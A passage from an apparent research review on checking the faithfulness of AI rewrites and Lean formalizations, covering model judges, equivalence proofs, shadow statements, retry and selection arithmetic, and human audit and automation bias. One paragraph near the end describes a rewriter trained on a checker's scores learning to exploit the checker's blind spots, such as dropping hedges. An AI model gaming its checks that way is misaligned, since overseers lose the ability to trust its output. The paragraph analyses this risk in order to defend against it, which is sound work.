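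Some of these errors are hard to see. One source statement is that a nonempty set of real *n*-by-*n* matrices contains the identity matrix if it is closed under products and inverses. The agent's version looks the same, but Mathlib gives every matrix an inverse, using the zero matrix when no true inverse exists. The set containing only the zero matrix therefore satisfies all the hypotheses but doesn't contain the identity. Gemini and one of the three human reviewers gave this translation 10 out of 10.

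Lean's error messages helped the agent much more with compiling than with meaning. Without any tools, GPT-5.2 produced 54 statements that compiled, of which the judges accepted 45. With error messages alone, it produced 203, of which they accepted 127. A model that keeps editing until the errors stop may remove part of the theorem. Across the set-ups with error messages, the judges accepted 82.9% of translations from runs of one or two steps and 11.5% from runs of 19 to 24 steps. Harder statements take more steps, so their difficulty, rather than the repeated editing, may explain the lower acceptance rate for long runs.

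The best-known check on the judges is weaker evidence of their accuracy than its 91.5% agreement rate suggests. The acceptance rule matched the majority verdict of three human reviewers on 54 of 59 translations by another system, Aristotle. But most of Aristotle's translations were correct, so accepting every translation that compiled would have matched the reviewers on 53.

The agent's translations are a better test of the acceptance rule because more of them were wrong. An expert confirmed that 67 of 70 accepted translations were correct, and the reviewers agreed with 54 of the 67 rejections. If these rates hold for all 198 translations that compiled, the rule was right about 91% of the time, while accepting everything would have been right about 70% of the time. Most of the rule's errors were rejections of correct translations.

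The human reviewers made mistakes too. Lean later showed that the majority had accepted at least three unfaithful translations. One omitted the condition $a \le b$, without which the statement is false, just as the extreme value theorem is false without "nonempty".

Requiring a second judge from another model family made almost no difference. Gemini approved 1,309 of the 1,326 translations that GPT-5.2 approved, or 98.7%. Two accurate judges would also agree often, so this figure doesn't prove that they share errors. The expert's sample included 72 translations that GPT-5.2 had approved, and the expert considered three of them wrong. Gemini approved all three and rejected two that the expert considered right. Three errors are too few to estimate how often a second judge would catch the first one's false approvals.

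### Judges that the rewriters have overtaken

Zhang and colleagues also had GPT-5.2 grade translations that two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, wrote without tools. Claude Opus 5.5, this time with access to Lean, then attributed each rejection to an error by the translator, an error by the judge, or a faulty textbook statement. GPT-6.1 Sol checked these classifications.

| Translator | Compiled | Accepted | Rejections that were translation errors |
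|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, no tools | 23.8% | 19.8% | 7 of 9 |
| GPT-5.2 agent | 87.2% | 57.7% | 54 of 67 |
| GPT-6 Astra, no tools | 94.3% | 83.3% | 1 of 25 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, no tools | 96.0% | 83.3% | 3 of 29 |

The agent's last figure comes from human reviewers, and the others come from the model review. Only 4 of the newer models' 54 rejected translations contained translation errors. The review attributed 32 of the other 50 rejections to errors by the judge, 11 to faulty textbook statements and 7 to both. For the newer models, the gap between compiled and accepted translations therefore mostly reflected GPT-5.2's mistakes as the judge.

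One reason for doubt is that Opus 5.5 reviewed its own translations as well as GPT-6 Astra's. The review also missed about one error in six when the researchers tested it on rejections that people had labelled. If it missed the newer models' errors at the same rate, the true number of errors would still be only about five.

Some of the evidence doesn't depend on a reviewer. In nine cases GPT-5.2 approved one newer model's translation and rejected the other's, although Lean proved the two equivalent. In one of these cases the two translations were identical, but GPT-5.2 scored one 10 and the other 2.

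This can happen even if the judge is no worse than before. Let $e$ be the share of compiling translations that are wrong, $f$ the judge's false rejection rate and $m$ its false approval rate. The share of its rejections that are real errors is

$$\frac{e(1-m)}{e(1-m) + (1-e)f}.$$

Suppose the judge rejects 10% of correct translations and accepts 10% of wrong ones. If 30% of the translations are wrong, 79% of the judge's rejections are correct. That share falls to half if 10% of the translations are wrong, and to 8% if 1% are wrong. As rewriters improve, a judge with the same error rates catches fewer wrong translations but rejects about as many correct ones. The same calculation applies to checks of ordinary prose.

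Zhang and colleagues reviewed only the newer models' rejected translations, so nobody knows how many of the accepted ones were wrong. The textbooks are also publicly available, and the models may have seen them in training.

A judge with no settled policy on whether to keep a source's mistakes can score translations of the faulty textbook statements inconsistently. One statement, about when a product of two spaces is compact, is false if one space is empty and the other isn't compact. GPT-6 Astra translated it literally, while Opus 5.5 added the condition that neither space is empty. The judge, GPT-5.2, scored the literal version 10 and rejected the repaired one, but did the reverse on another false statement.

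The literal version is right if we judge on meaning alone. But a topologist might reply that everyone in the field takes "nonempty" for granted, in which case the condition is shared background knowledge and both versions are faithful.

### Checking a whole textbook

Errors are more common when Mathlib lacks the necessary definitions. In *Formalizing Numerical Analysis* (Meek, Ge and colleagues, 2026), an agent translated a textbook on numerical methods for differential equations, most of which Mathlib doesn't cover. It produced statements with complete proofs for 84 of the book's 175 definitions and results, and statements with unfinished proofs for 12 more.

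To check the meaning, a judge answered two yes-or-no questions about each statement:

| Does the Lean statement imply the textbook's? | Does the textbook's statement imply the Lean one? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Faithful |
| Yes | No | Stronger |
| No | Yes or no | Different |

Meek and colleagues accept a formal statement that is stronger than the textbook's. This is reasonable for a proved theorem, because proving the stronger statement also proves the textbook's. In prose, a stronger claim may be unsupported, so accepting stronger rewrites would allow the most common kind of drift.

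The researchers ran the check in two ways. In the direct version, DeepSeek V4 Pro compared the Lean statement with the textbook. In the round trip, DeepSeek translated the Lean back into English without seeing the textbook, and gpt-oss-120b, a model from another family, compared the two English texts. They also applied both versions to two earlier projects, M2F and RepoProver.

| Project | "Different", direct | "Different", round trip | Statements on which the two checks agreed |
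|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical analysis textbook | 42% | 40% | 72.6% |
| M2F | 25% | 26% | 74.7% |
| RepoProver | 18% | 19% | 78.4% |

The overall rates match closely, but the checks often disagreed about which statements were wrong. Two unrelated checks with these rates would agree on 52% to 70% of statements by chance. The checks' Cohen's kappa is only about 0.3 to 0.4, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. They also aren't fully independent, because DeepSeek read the Lean code in both, and if it misread a definition, both could go wrong. The M2F figure also needs caution, because nearly all the English text for that project came from M2F's own descriptions of its Lean code rather than from a textbook.

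Three faults recurred in the numerical analysis project:

- **Missing parts.** One textbook definition introduces three related quantities, and the Lean version defines only one.
- **Added hypotheses.** A theorem gained the assumption that a certain matrix is invertible.
- **Restricted cases.** A theorem about *n*-by-*n* matrices of any size became seven separate theorems, for *n* from 1 to 7.

All three make the result weaker, so a successful proof can't reveal them. The project contained neither of the usual signs of an unfinished formalization, `sorry` and added axioms.

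Two of the researchers regraded 20 of the direct judge's verdicts and agreed with 18, including all ten approvals. The other two were false rejections. In one, the textbook calls a matrix stable if some constant bounds all its powers. The Lean definition takes the bound as an input, and a user then states that a suitable bound exists. This is a common Mathlib convention, but the judge treated the input as an extra hypothesis. If two in ten "different" verdicts are wrong throughout the project, the real rate of differences is about a third rather than 42%, though a sample of 20 is too small for a precise estimate.

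### Proving two statements equivalent

If two versions of a statement, $A$ and $B$, are already in Lean, a program can compare them without a judge. It assumes $A$ and looks for a proof of $B$, then does the reverse. If Lean accepts both proofs, the two versions are logically equivalent.

Two statements can be logically equivalent but differ in meaning. Any two theorems, such as Pythagoras's theorem and the theorem that there are infinitely many primes, imply each other, because the proof of one can ignore the other. BEq, the method that Zhang and colleagues adapted, therefore requires each proof to use the statement it assumes. Their version also allows only a few attempts at a fairly short proof. Success suggests that the statements are closely related, since a short proof from one to the other would otherwise be unlikely.

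These limits also make failures uninformative. Zhang and colleagues tried the method on 183 pairs of accepted translations of the same textbook statements. It proved 113 equivalent and left 70 unresolved. It succeeded on all 46 pairs that had the same form after standardisation, but on only 67 of the 137 with different forms. Failure therefore depends heavily on how differently two statements are written, which can vary widely even between faithful translations.

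An unresolved pair might contain different statements, or equivalent ones whose proof of equivalence was too long to find. If both are true, Lean can't prove that they differ, because the claim "$A$ does not imply $B$" is false whenever $B$ is true. Lean can prove a difference only when one of them is false, as with the version of the extreme value theorem that omits "nonempty".

One way to leave fewer pairs unresolved is to divide the theorem into smaller parts. This is the approach of Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *ShadowBench*, a test with 178 postgraduate and research problems. Experts prepare a reference statement $T$ for each problem, and a model proposes simpler statements $S_1, \dots, S_n$, called shadows. Lean confirms that $T$ implies every shadow and that the shadows together imply $T$. If $T$ has two conclusions, for example, each shadow can contain one of them. A new translation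 $\hat{T}$ passes if its proof checks and Lean can establish

$$\hat{T} \Rightarrow S_i \ \text{ for every } i, \qquad \text{and} \qquad S_1 \wedge \dots \wedge S_n \Rightarrow \hat{T}.$$

The shadows together are equivalent to $T$, so if $\hat{T}$ passes, it is also equivalent to $T$. The method checks the same equivalence as a direct proof, but in parts that are easier for Lean to prove. The failed parts also show where a translation may have gone wrong.

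Two experts judged the translations that compiled, and considered about 18% of them correct.

| Checker | Agreement with the experts | Correct translations accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Compiling | 17.8% | 100% |
| Majority of nine votes from three models | 78.5% | 9.3% |
| Equivalence with the reference (BEq+) | 80.6% | 18.6% |
| Shadows | 98.8% | 93.0% |

Only the shadow method agreed with the experts more often than a checker that rejected everything, which would agree about 82% of the time. The three model judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, rejected nine in ten of the correct translations. The shadow method's remaining errors were false rejections caused by mismatched names.

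The best system, Claude Code with Opus 4.8 and a set of Lean tools, wrote translations that compiled for 61.8% of the problems but passed for only 11.2%. Of the 110 translations that compiled, 20 passed because they both implied the intended theorem and followed from it. Another 20 only followed from it, so they were weaker, and 5 only implied it, so they were stronger. Lean could establish neither direction for the other 65. Models that rewrite prose tend to make claims stronger, but here weaker versions were four times as common as stronger ones. The agent had to prove whatever it stated, which may have favoured easier theorems.

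The shadow method still depends on people to get the reference right. Han and colleagues withdrew one problem after finding an error in its reference statement. Once the reference is correct, the same shadows can check any number of translations.

Some methods need no reference. In *The Faithfulness Gap*, Mohammad and Sheikh (2026) have a model read the source and list statements that should follow from it and statements that should not. They translate these into Lean and test which ones follow from the formal version. On 2,183 pairs of English and Lean statements, many with deliberate changes, the method caught 89.6% of the changes and wrongly rejected 3.0% of the faithful statements. A model judge caught 63.3% of the changes.

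The method may do less well on unplanned errors, because its tests target the same four kinds of change that the benchmark contains. Lean has about 30 seconds to run each test, and if it can't settle the test in that time, the program records the result as unknown rather than as a failure.

### Meaning that lies outside the statement

In a large project, almost all of the main theorem's meaning may be in the definitions it refers to. *MechAlign* (Shen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) examines a theorem from OpenAI's collection of Lean projects, which accompany 173 mathematical manuscripts. The corresponding manuscript's result is that a certain kind of two-dimensional geometric object exists. The Lean theorem is a single line that refers to a definition called `MainStatement`, which refers to further definitions.

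Shen and colleagues wrote a program that collects every definition the statement depends on and leaves out the proofs. It selected 24 of the 4,550 declarations that the theorem's file brings in. None of the 24 requires the object to be two-dimensional, so the Lean theorem is weaker than the manuscript's. OpenAI discloses this in its notes on the project. But when Shen and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra access to the whole project, the model focused on proof details and wrongly reported that the theorem matched the manuscript.

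This is a single case, and their wider review of 201 main results is preliminary. They have not yet compared their method with simpler ones. The case does show that a checker needs the definitions as well as the theorem, and that giving it every file may not be enough. Supplying the definitions also does not make an unreliable judge reliable. When Zhang and colleagues added the relevant Mathlib definitions to GPT-5.2's prompt, it accepted only 8 of 16 translations that people considered faithful, the same number as without them.

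The meaning of the English source can also depend on text elsewhere. *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* (Feng, Mao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a linear algebra textbook, which says early on that its results hold for both real and complex numbers. A later exercise doesn't repeat this, and its reference version in the widely used ProofNet benchmark covers only the complex numbers. Experts accepted that version for one benchmark, and other experts corrected it for a later one.

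Feng and colleagues had models mark which phrases in the English and Lean texts correspond, and label each match as faithful or not. Across 460 statements, GPT-6 Astra's overall verdicts had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on faithful and unfaithful statements) of 93.1%. But it located every fault in only 34.3% of the faulty statements, and in only 4.5% of those with more than one fault. Correcting only the fault that a model reports will therefore often leave another in place.

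The researchers also removed the surrounding text from 146 items, which left 85 without a definite answer. GPT-6 Astra recognised only 28.2% of these 85 as undecidable. For the rest, it usually assumed an interpretation and judged the translation by it. When the researchers stated each interpretation, the model gave the right verdict on both versions in 96.9% of cases. A user can avoid much of this problem by giving the checker the paper's notation and standing assumptions along with the theorem.

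### Misstated problems, and how people checked recent proofs

A proof can be valid and still solve the wrong problem. In February 2022, OpenAI published machine-checked proofs of competition problems, and a reader noticed a typo in one of the formal statements, which gave $f$ a formula meant for the function $g$. Polu (2022), who worked on the project at OpenAI, agreed that the mistake made the problem "much easier than the original one", and added that the proof was still valid for the statement shown. Student contractors had written the formal statements, and this was not the first such error.

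Errors like this also distort benchmarks. When Han and colleagues tested their method on ProofNet, they left out 31% of its problems because other researchers had already found faults in the reference statements. A system can score well on such a problem by proving a statement other than the intended one.

Programs that use Lean to check ordinary proofs face the same risk at every step. *FaithSieve*, by Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), therefore counts a Lean proof as evidence only in proportion to how well the formal statement matches the original step. A model scores the premises, the conclusion and the statement as a whole from 0 to 1, and the program combines the scores as

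$$S = \sqrt{S_{\text{premises}} \times S_{\text{conclusion}}} \times S_{\text{whole}}.$$

Multiplying the scores means a perfect conclusion can't make up for missing premises. On 350 olympiad problems, the full system correctly identified the first error, or found that there was none, in 81.4% of cases, compared with 72.3% when GPT-5.4 judged the proofs directly. The system also divides proofs into smaller steps, so the score accounts for only part of the gain. The score also relies on a model's reading of the two statements.

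For major AI-produced proofs in 2026, people checked the mathematics as well as the Lean code. One such proof raised the lower bound on the share of the Riemann zeta function's zeros that satisfy the Riemann hypothesis from 41.6% to 67.2%. According to Anthropic, two of its mathematicians studied and validated Claude's paper and wrote a short version for experts, and Claude also produced a formal proof. This procedure is good because people who have followed the paper's argument can know what the argument proves without relying on the formal statement.

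OpenAI released ten other results with Lean proofs and files that let anyone recheck them with an independent program. *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, a blog post by the company noze, reports that the ten main files contain no `sorry` and no added axioms. It adds that a person still has to read each formal statement and decide whether it is the conjecture named in the title, because an error there would produce a true theorem that is not the intended one.

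That reading is easier if a person writes the statement. In one demonstration, Lean's creator, de Moura, wrote the definition of a prime and the statement that there are infinitely many, and Claude Code wrote the proof. The mathematician then has to get only a few lines right, however long the proof is. Those lines can still contain mistakes, as OpenAI's competition problems showed.

Simple tests can catch some of the mistakes. *Formal Conjectures*, a collection of formal statements of open problems, welcomes short proofs and counterexamples that test its definitions. For the extreme value theorem, the obvious sets to try are a single point and the empty set. Trying the empty set would show that "nonempty" was missing.

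## How should checks be combined, and what must people still read?

The checks that are most exact and take the least effort should come first. People should then read the claims on which checkers disagree, the claims that matter most, and a random sample of whatever passed. No study seems to have tested this sequence on technical rewrites, so this recommendation is based on studies of the separate steps and some arithmetic. Human readers can't be relied on to catch every error the checks miss, because they often overlook half or more of the errors that researchers plant.

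### The order of the checks

1. List the source's commitments before anyone rewrites it, and have the author correct the list.
2. Lock the numbers, technical terms and hedges.
3. Run programs that compare the locked items as soon as the rewrite exists.
4. Have a model judge look for each listed commitment in the rewrite, then look for claims that the source doesn't make.
5. Give whatever passed to a second checker that tends to miss different changes.
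6. Send a person the disagreements and all the high-stakes claims.

The list comes first because an omission leaves nothing in the rewrite for a judge to examine. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) built 500 pairs of medical consultation notes in which one note had a single error that the other lacked. They measured how often a judge gave the flawed note the lower score. Guessing would give 0.5. Eight judge designs scored between 0.79 and 0.94 when the error was an added or altered fact, but between 0.50 and 0.63 when a fact was missing. Rewording the prompt and taking votes did not solve the problem.

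Listing the facts in the conversation and then asking whether the note contained each one helped detect omissions. But the more sensitive of two such methods flagged only 36.9% of the notes with an omission, along with 6.2% of the sound notes. Both methods failed when a fact missing from one part of the note appeared elsewhere in it. Such checks could also miss a rewrite that dropped "in mice" from its conclusion but kept it in the methods section.

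In a smaller test with a different judge model, the lists did worse on added or altered facts. On 20 pairs with such changes, asking one general question gave a perfect score, while two list-based versions scored 0.58 and 0.70. The fourth step therefore needs both the lists and the general question.

Programs should check a draft before a judge does, because they cost almost nothing to run and a draft that is missing a number isn't worth paying a judge to read. They should run again after every correction. The judge can then use a checklist to concentrate on scope, causality and certainty. Using a checklist removed most of the false approvals in Kaliutau's experiment.

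The second checker should be able to object to a rewrite but not overrule the first checker's objections. Pavlíček and colleagues let the second stage of their fact-checking procedure replace the first judge's verdicts. Overall accuracy rose, but the second stage also overturned 4–5% of the first judge's correct verdicts.

Someone also has to decide in advance which claims are high-stakes. When Fox and colleagues had two models grade the importance of the same details without a rubric, the models' agreement was barely above chance (kappa 0.18). With a written rubric, kappa was 0.66, although for a different pair of models and different items. For a paper, a simple rule would be to treat as high-stakes every claim in the abstract and every result that someone might act on.

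### A thousand claims

Suppose a model rewrites 1,000 claims and changes the meaning of 200. A checker misses 25% of the changed claims and wrongly rejects 5% of the intact ones. A second checker with the same error rates then reads the claims the first one accepted. The figures in the table hold if the two checkers' false rejections are independent.

| Stage | Changed | Intact | Share changed |
|---|---|---|---|
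| After rewriting | 200 | 800 | 20% |
| Passed the first checker | 50 | 760 | 6.2% |
| Passed both, if their misses are independent | 12.5 | 722 | 1.7% |
| Passed both, if the second misses 60% of what the first missed | 30 | 722 | 4.0% |

The checker catches three quarters of the changes, but about one in sixteen of the 810 claims it passes is still wrong. *Odds Law* (2026) gives a quick way to calculate this. Before the check, the odds that a claim is intact are 4 to 1. Passing multiplies them by the ratio of the two pass rates:

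$$\frac{0.8}{0.2} \times \frac{0.95}{0.25} = 4 \times 3.8 = 15.2.$$

Odds of 15.2 to 1 mean that 6.2% of the passed claims are changed. If a better rewriter changed only 5% of claims, the share of changed claims among those passed by the same checker would fall to 1.4%.

That assumes the better rewriter's errors are no harder to spot, but they may well be harder. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) compared programs by 17 models on a set of coding problems. Only 1.5% of the wrong programs by Vicuna-7B, a weak model, passed the problems' basic tests, compared with 31% of those by GPT-4o. A checker's error rates are therefore worth measuring again whenever the rewriter changes.

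In the last row of the table, the two checkers reject 248 claims between them, 78 of which are intact. A person may not have time to read a quarter of the claims, so it matters which ones the checkers flag. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 points. To reach the same reliability, one needed people to review 39.2% of its output and the other 29.6%.

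A reviewer can also do harm by overruling a correct objection. If the reviewer wrongly clears a tenth of the 170 changed claims among those 248, the number of changed claims left in the text rises by 17, from 30 to 47. A safer default is to restore the source's wording whenever a checker objects, unless the reviewer can show that both versions make the same claim.

### Retrying until a rewrite passes

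Many automated systems send a rejected rewrite back to the model for another attempt. Suppose each attempt is independent of the last and has the same 20% chance of changing the meaning. With only the first checker, the results for the 1,000 claims are as follows.

| Attempt | Claims rewritten | Claims that pass | Changed claims that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1,000 | 810 | 50 |
| Second | 190 | 154 | 9.5 |
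| Third | 36 | 29 | 1.8 |
| All later attempts | 7 | 7 | 0.4 |
| Total | | 1,000 | 62 |

The share of passed claims whose meaning changed stays at 6.2%, because the same checker is used on every attempt, but the number of such claims rises from 50 to about 62. Restoring the source's wording for the 190 rejected claims would have kept the number at 50.

Real claims differ in difficulty, which makes retrying less reliable. Suppose the model changes the meaning of 10% of 800 easy claims and 60% of 200 hard ones. The first attempt gives the same result as before, with 50 changed claims among the 810 that pass. But about half of the rejected claims are now hard ones, and more than a quarter of the hard claims that pass are changed. Retrying until everything passes therefore leaves about 79 changed claims, compared with 62 when all claims are equally difficult.

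In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) found this pattern in code. Problems that needed more attempts tended to be harder, and programs that passed the basic tests on those problems were more likely to be wrong. Even if computing were free, the best number of attempts was often below ten. It may be better not to use a weak model at all if a wrong program does more harm than a correct one does good.

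Generating a new rewrite is different from checking the same one again, as *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) also notes. Repeated checks can let more errors through. In one set of mathematics problems that Iyengar analysed, a third of the wrong answers got past at least six of eight model judges. Taking the majority of nine calls raised the share of wrong answers accepted from 50.7% to 53.4%. On a set of science questions, the same procedure cut that share by a quarter.

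### Choosing or training by the checker's score

Instead of accepting the first rewrite that passes, a system can write many drafts and keep the one with the highest score. The result then depends on how the checker behaves at the top of its scale. Suppose it gives its top score to 10% of intact drafts and 20% of changed ones, perhaps because confident sentences score well. Among drafts with the top score, the changed share is

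$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.2}{0.2 \times 0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.1} = \frac{1}{3}.$$

With 20 drafts, there is a 92% chance that at least one has the top score. Choosing by score would therefore select a draft whose meaning has changed about a third of the time, while choosing at random would do so a fifth of the time. A checker like this could still have the error rates in the first table, so a pass-or-fail test would not reveal the problem.

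Choosing the answer with the highest combined score from many judges can also work well. In Iyengar's data, this method gave correct answers on 86–93% of the mathematics problems, compared with about 81% when judges only accepted or rejected answers. On the science questions it gave about 43%, worse than the 46–49% from a single judge call.

Training a rewriter on the checker's verdicts carries a similar risk. Suppose the 50 changed claims that pass have all lost a hedge, and the 150 that fail all contain other kinds of error. A rewriter trained to pass the check will learn to avoid those other errors but not to keep the hedges. The checker will then reject few claims, nearly all of them intact. This looks like a great improvement, but the checker will miss every change the rewriter still makes. The rewriter might also drop more hedges if doing so raised its score. Stroebl and colleagues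 likewise warn that models trained with imperfect checkers may learn to exploit the checkers' weaknesses.

Collecting training examples by retrying many times adds to the problem. According to *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026), drawing many samples lets in wrong solutions that pass too rarely to appear in a few attempts. A person, or a checker not used for training or selection, should measure the result.

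### Auditing what passed

The simplest way to find changed claims that every checker approved is to draw passed claims at random and compare each with its source. If a sample of $n$ claims contains no errors, the upper 95% limit on the error rate $p$ comes from

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

Finding no errors in 300 claims puts the error rate below about 1%, and finding three puts it below about 2.6%. Finding none in a small sample is much less reassuring, because with a true rate of 6.2%, a sample of 20 claims would contain no errors 28% of the time.

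The rule assumes that the claims are independent. Checking 300 claims from three papers provides less evidence than checking one claim from each of 300 papers, because a model may repeat an error throughout a paper. The rule also assumes that the reviewer notices every change. A reviewer who notices only half of the changes and finds none in 300 claims can rule out only true rates above about 2%.

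A sample large enough to bound an error rate may be too small to show which of two checkers is better. In Pavlíček and colleagues' study, 300 claims were usually enough to detect differences of four to eight percentage points between procedures, but never a difference of three.

Planted edits measure how many changes the checkers and reviewers miss, which random samples can't do. Someone mixes a few into the ordinary work and removes them before anyone uses the text. If the checker passes 25 of 100 such edits, its true miss rate for changes of that kind is probably between 17% and 35%. The planted edits also show how attentive the human reviewers are, and so how far to trust a sample in which the reviewers found nothing.

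The planted edits should resemble the changes the rewriter makes, and should include omissions. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran AI models and two commercial review tools on them. The best system found 71 errors, and all the systems together found 93. The seven they all missed were omissions. Litvak did not count false alarms, so the combined result doesn't show how much work it would take to check everything the systems flagged.

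Mixing the edits into live work may also keep reviewers alert. *Too Much of the Same* (2026) cites several studies of visual search, including one with newly trained airport screeners, in which people missed targets more often when the targets were rare. If the same holds for reading, reviewers will miss a larger share of changes in meaning as rewriters improve and such changes become rarer.

The timing of feedback may matter too. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), people supervised an AI agent that sometimes made a mistake without any visible sign. They fixed 12 of 24 such mistakes when the task came straight after an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The samples are small, but they suggest that telling reviewers about a planted edit makes them more attentive only briefly, so the next item is a poor test of how carefully they usually check.

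### How well people spot changes

Human review removes some errors. *For the record*, a review of AI documentation in dentistry and medicine, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, one AI draft described a splint that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians who used the draft removed the error, but the least experienced did not.

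People do less well on planted errors. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which physicians caught about a quarter to a third of the omissions in clinical notes, and a similar share of the other errors. In another, clinicians who had the source beside the text found 50.4% of the omissions. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewing AI ratings of teaching videos caught 44% of the planted errors, including 55% of the largest but only 29% of the smallest. They also objected to 10% of the correct ratings. When they disagreed with the AI's rating, they often left their own unchanged.

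Comparing two sentences about a technical result should be easier than any of these tasks. But a reviewer who reads a whole page and approves it probably misses most of the small changes.

One reason may be that people judge a text as a whole. *Averaging Bias* (Zhang, Feng and Zhou, 2026) examined four collections of summaries that people had labelled faithful or unfaithful. Under the strict rule, one unsupported sentence makes the whole summary unfaithful. In two of the collections, averaging a model's verdicts on the individual sentences matched the human labels better than applying the strict rule, for each of the five models. The other two collections gave mixed results.

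The researchers also looked at summaries that people had called faithful even though all five models had objected to the same sentence. In the largest collection, a reviewer confirmed 24 of 27 such objections. Reviewers should therefore give a verdict on each commitment, as the model judge does, and the audit should record those verdicts separately.

Experts also disagree about what counts as an error. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which ten clinicians judged whether an automated checker's objections were genuine. Their agreement was 0.24 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, similar to the low agreement on certainty among Belem and colleagues' annotators. Similarly, when mathematicians reviewed Lean translations, a majority of three reviewers approved some that turned out to be unfaithful. When reviewers disagree because they apply different standards, adding a third won't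 resolve it, but a written rule about which changes are acceptable might.

### Whether an automatic approval makes people careless

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output and to discount evidence against it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), it leads people to follow wrong advice and to overlook problems the machine did not flag. Overlooked problems are the main danger here, because reviewers may skim a claim that two checkers have already approved.

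Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, tested something close to this. They asked 162 members of the public to judge 15 AI-generated answers about three articles on wildlife conservation. About 30% of the answers were wrong. One group had the full article, another had the three most relevant paragraphs, and the third had only an explanation by a second model, which the researchers described to participants as a different AI that would check the answer.

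| What people saw | Answers accepted | Judgments that were right | Seconds per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 71.5% | 85.7% | 45.8 |
| Three paragraphs | 64.7% | 83.1% | 33.0 |
| Second model's explanation | 86.5% | 80.8% | 25.4 |

A perfect reviewer would have accepted about 70% of the answers. The difference in overall accuracy was not statistically significant, but the figures in the table imply that people accepted far more of the wrong answers when they saw the explanation (roughly 60%) than when they had the article (about 26%) or the paragraphs (about 19%). They were no less confident in their judgments when they saw the explanation.

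This was a harsh test, because the researchers had told the second model to justify each answer, and it usually did so even when the answer was wrong. A checker that flagged most wrong answers would mislead people less often. But the claims in an audit are the ones the checkers have approved, so any changed claim among them comes with a mistaken approval.

The remedy is to hide the checkers' verdicts at first. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites evidence that people rely less on an AI's recommendation if they have to decide before they see it. A reviewer could record a verdict on each commitment, then see the checkers' verdicts and look again at any commitment where theirs differ from the reviewer's. The reviewer should also get some claims that both checkers approved, mixed in with those on which they disagreed, so that the reviewer can't guess the verdicts on a claim from the fact that it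 was sent for review.

### What to put in front of a reviewer

Reviewers need help finding the right source passage, even when the source is beside the rewrite. In *Spatial Visual Analytics for Multi-Document Summary Verification* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), 18 people checked summaries of 60 documents. They answered 6.33 of 10 questions correctly in about 12 minutes when the documents were in a plain list beside the summary, and 8.61 in about 8 minutes when the documents were arranged by relevance to the summary. The gains came mostly from questions about which documents and topics were relevant, and all the displays already linked each claim to its evidence. The study supports bringing the right passage to the reviewer, but it doesn't show that people then compare the two texts more accurately.

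Marking every altered word makes a missing "about" obvious after a light polish, but after a thorough rewording nearly every word is marked and the important change is hard to find. *Making Revisions Understandable* (2026) contrasts this word-by-word comparison with methods that match phrases by meaning and show what the writer deleted, replaced or added. The matching can be wrong, so the reviewer should be able to open the full paragraph.

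Kaliutau recommends keeping the original phrase next to the edited sentence. An omission has no edited sentence to show, so the display has to start from the list of commitments. A useful example is *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle and colleagues, 2026), an interface for researchers who question an AI about papers. It shows the papers' relevant claims in two groups, those the AI's answer includes and those it leaves out.

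An author polishing a single paper can read every important claim this way. Checking 40 such claims would take half an hour if each took about as long as an answer did for people who had the full article in Irons and colleagues' study.
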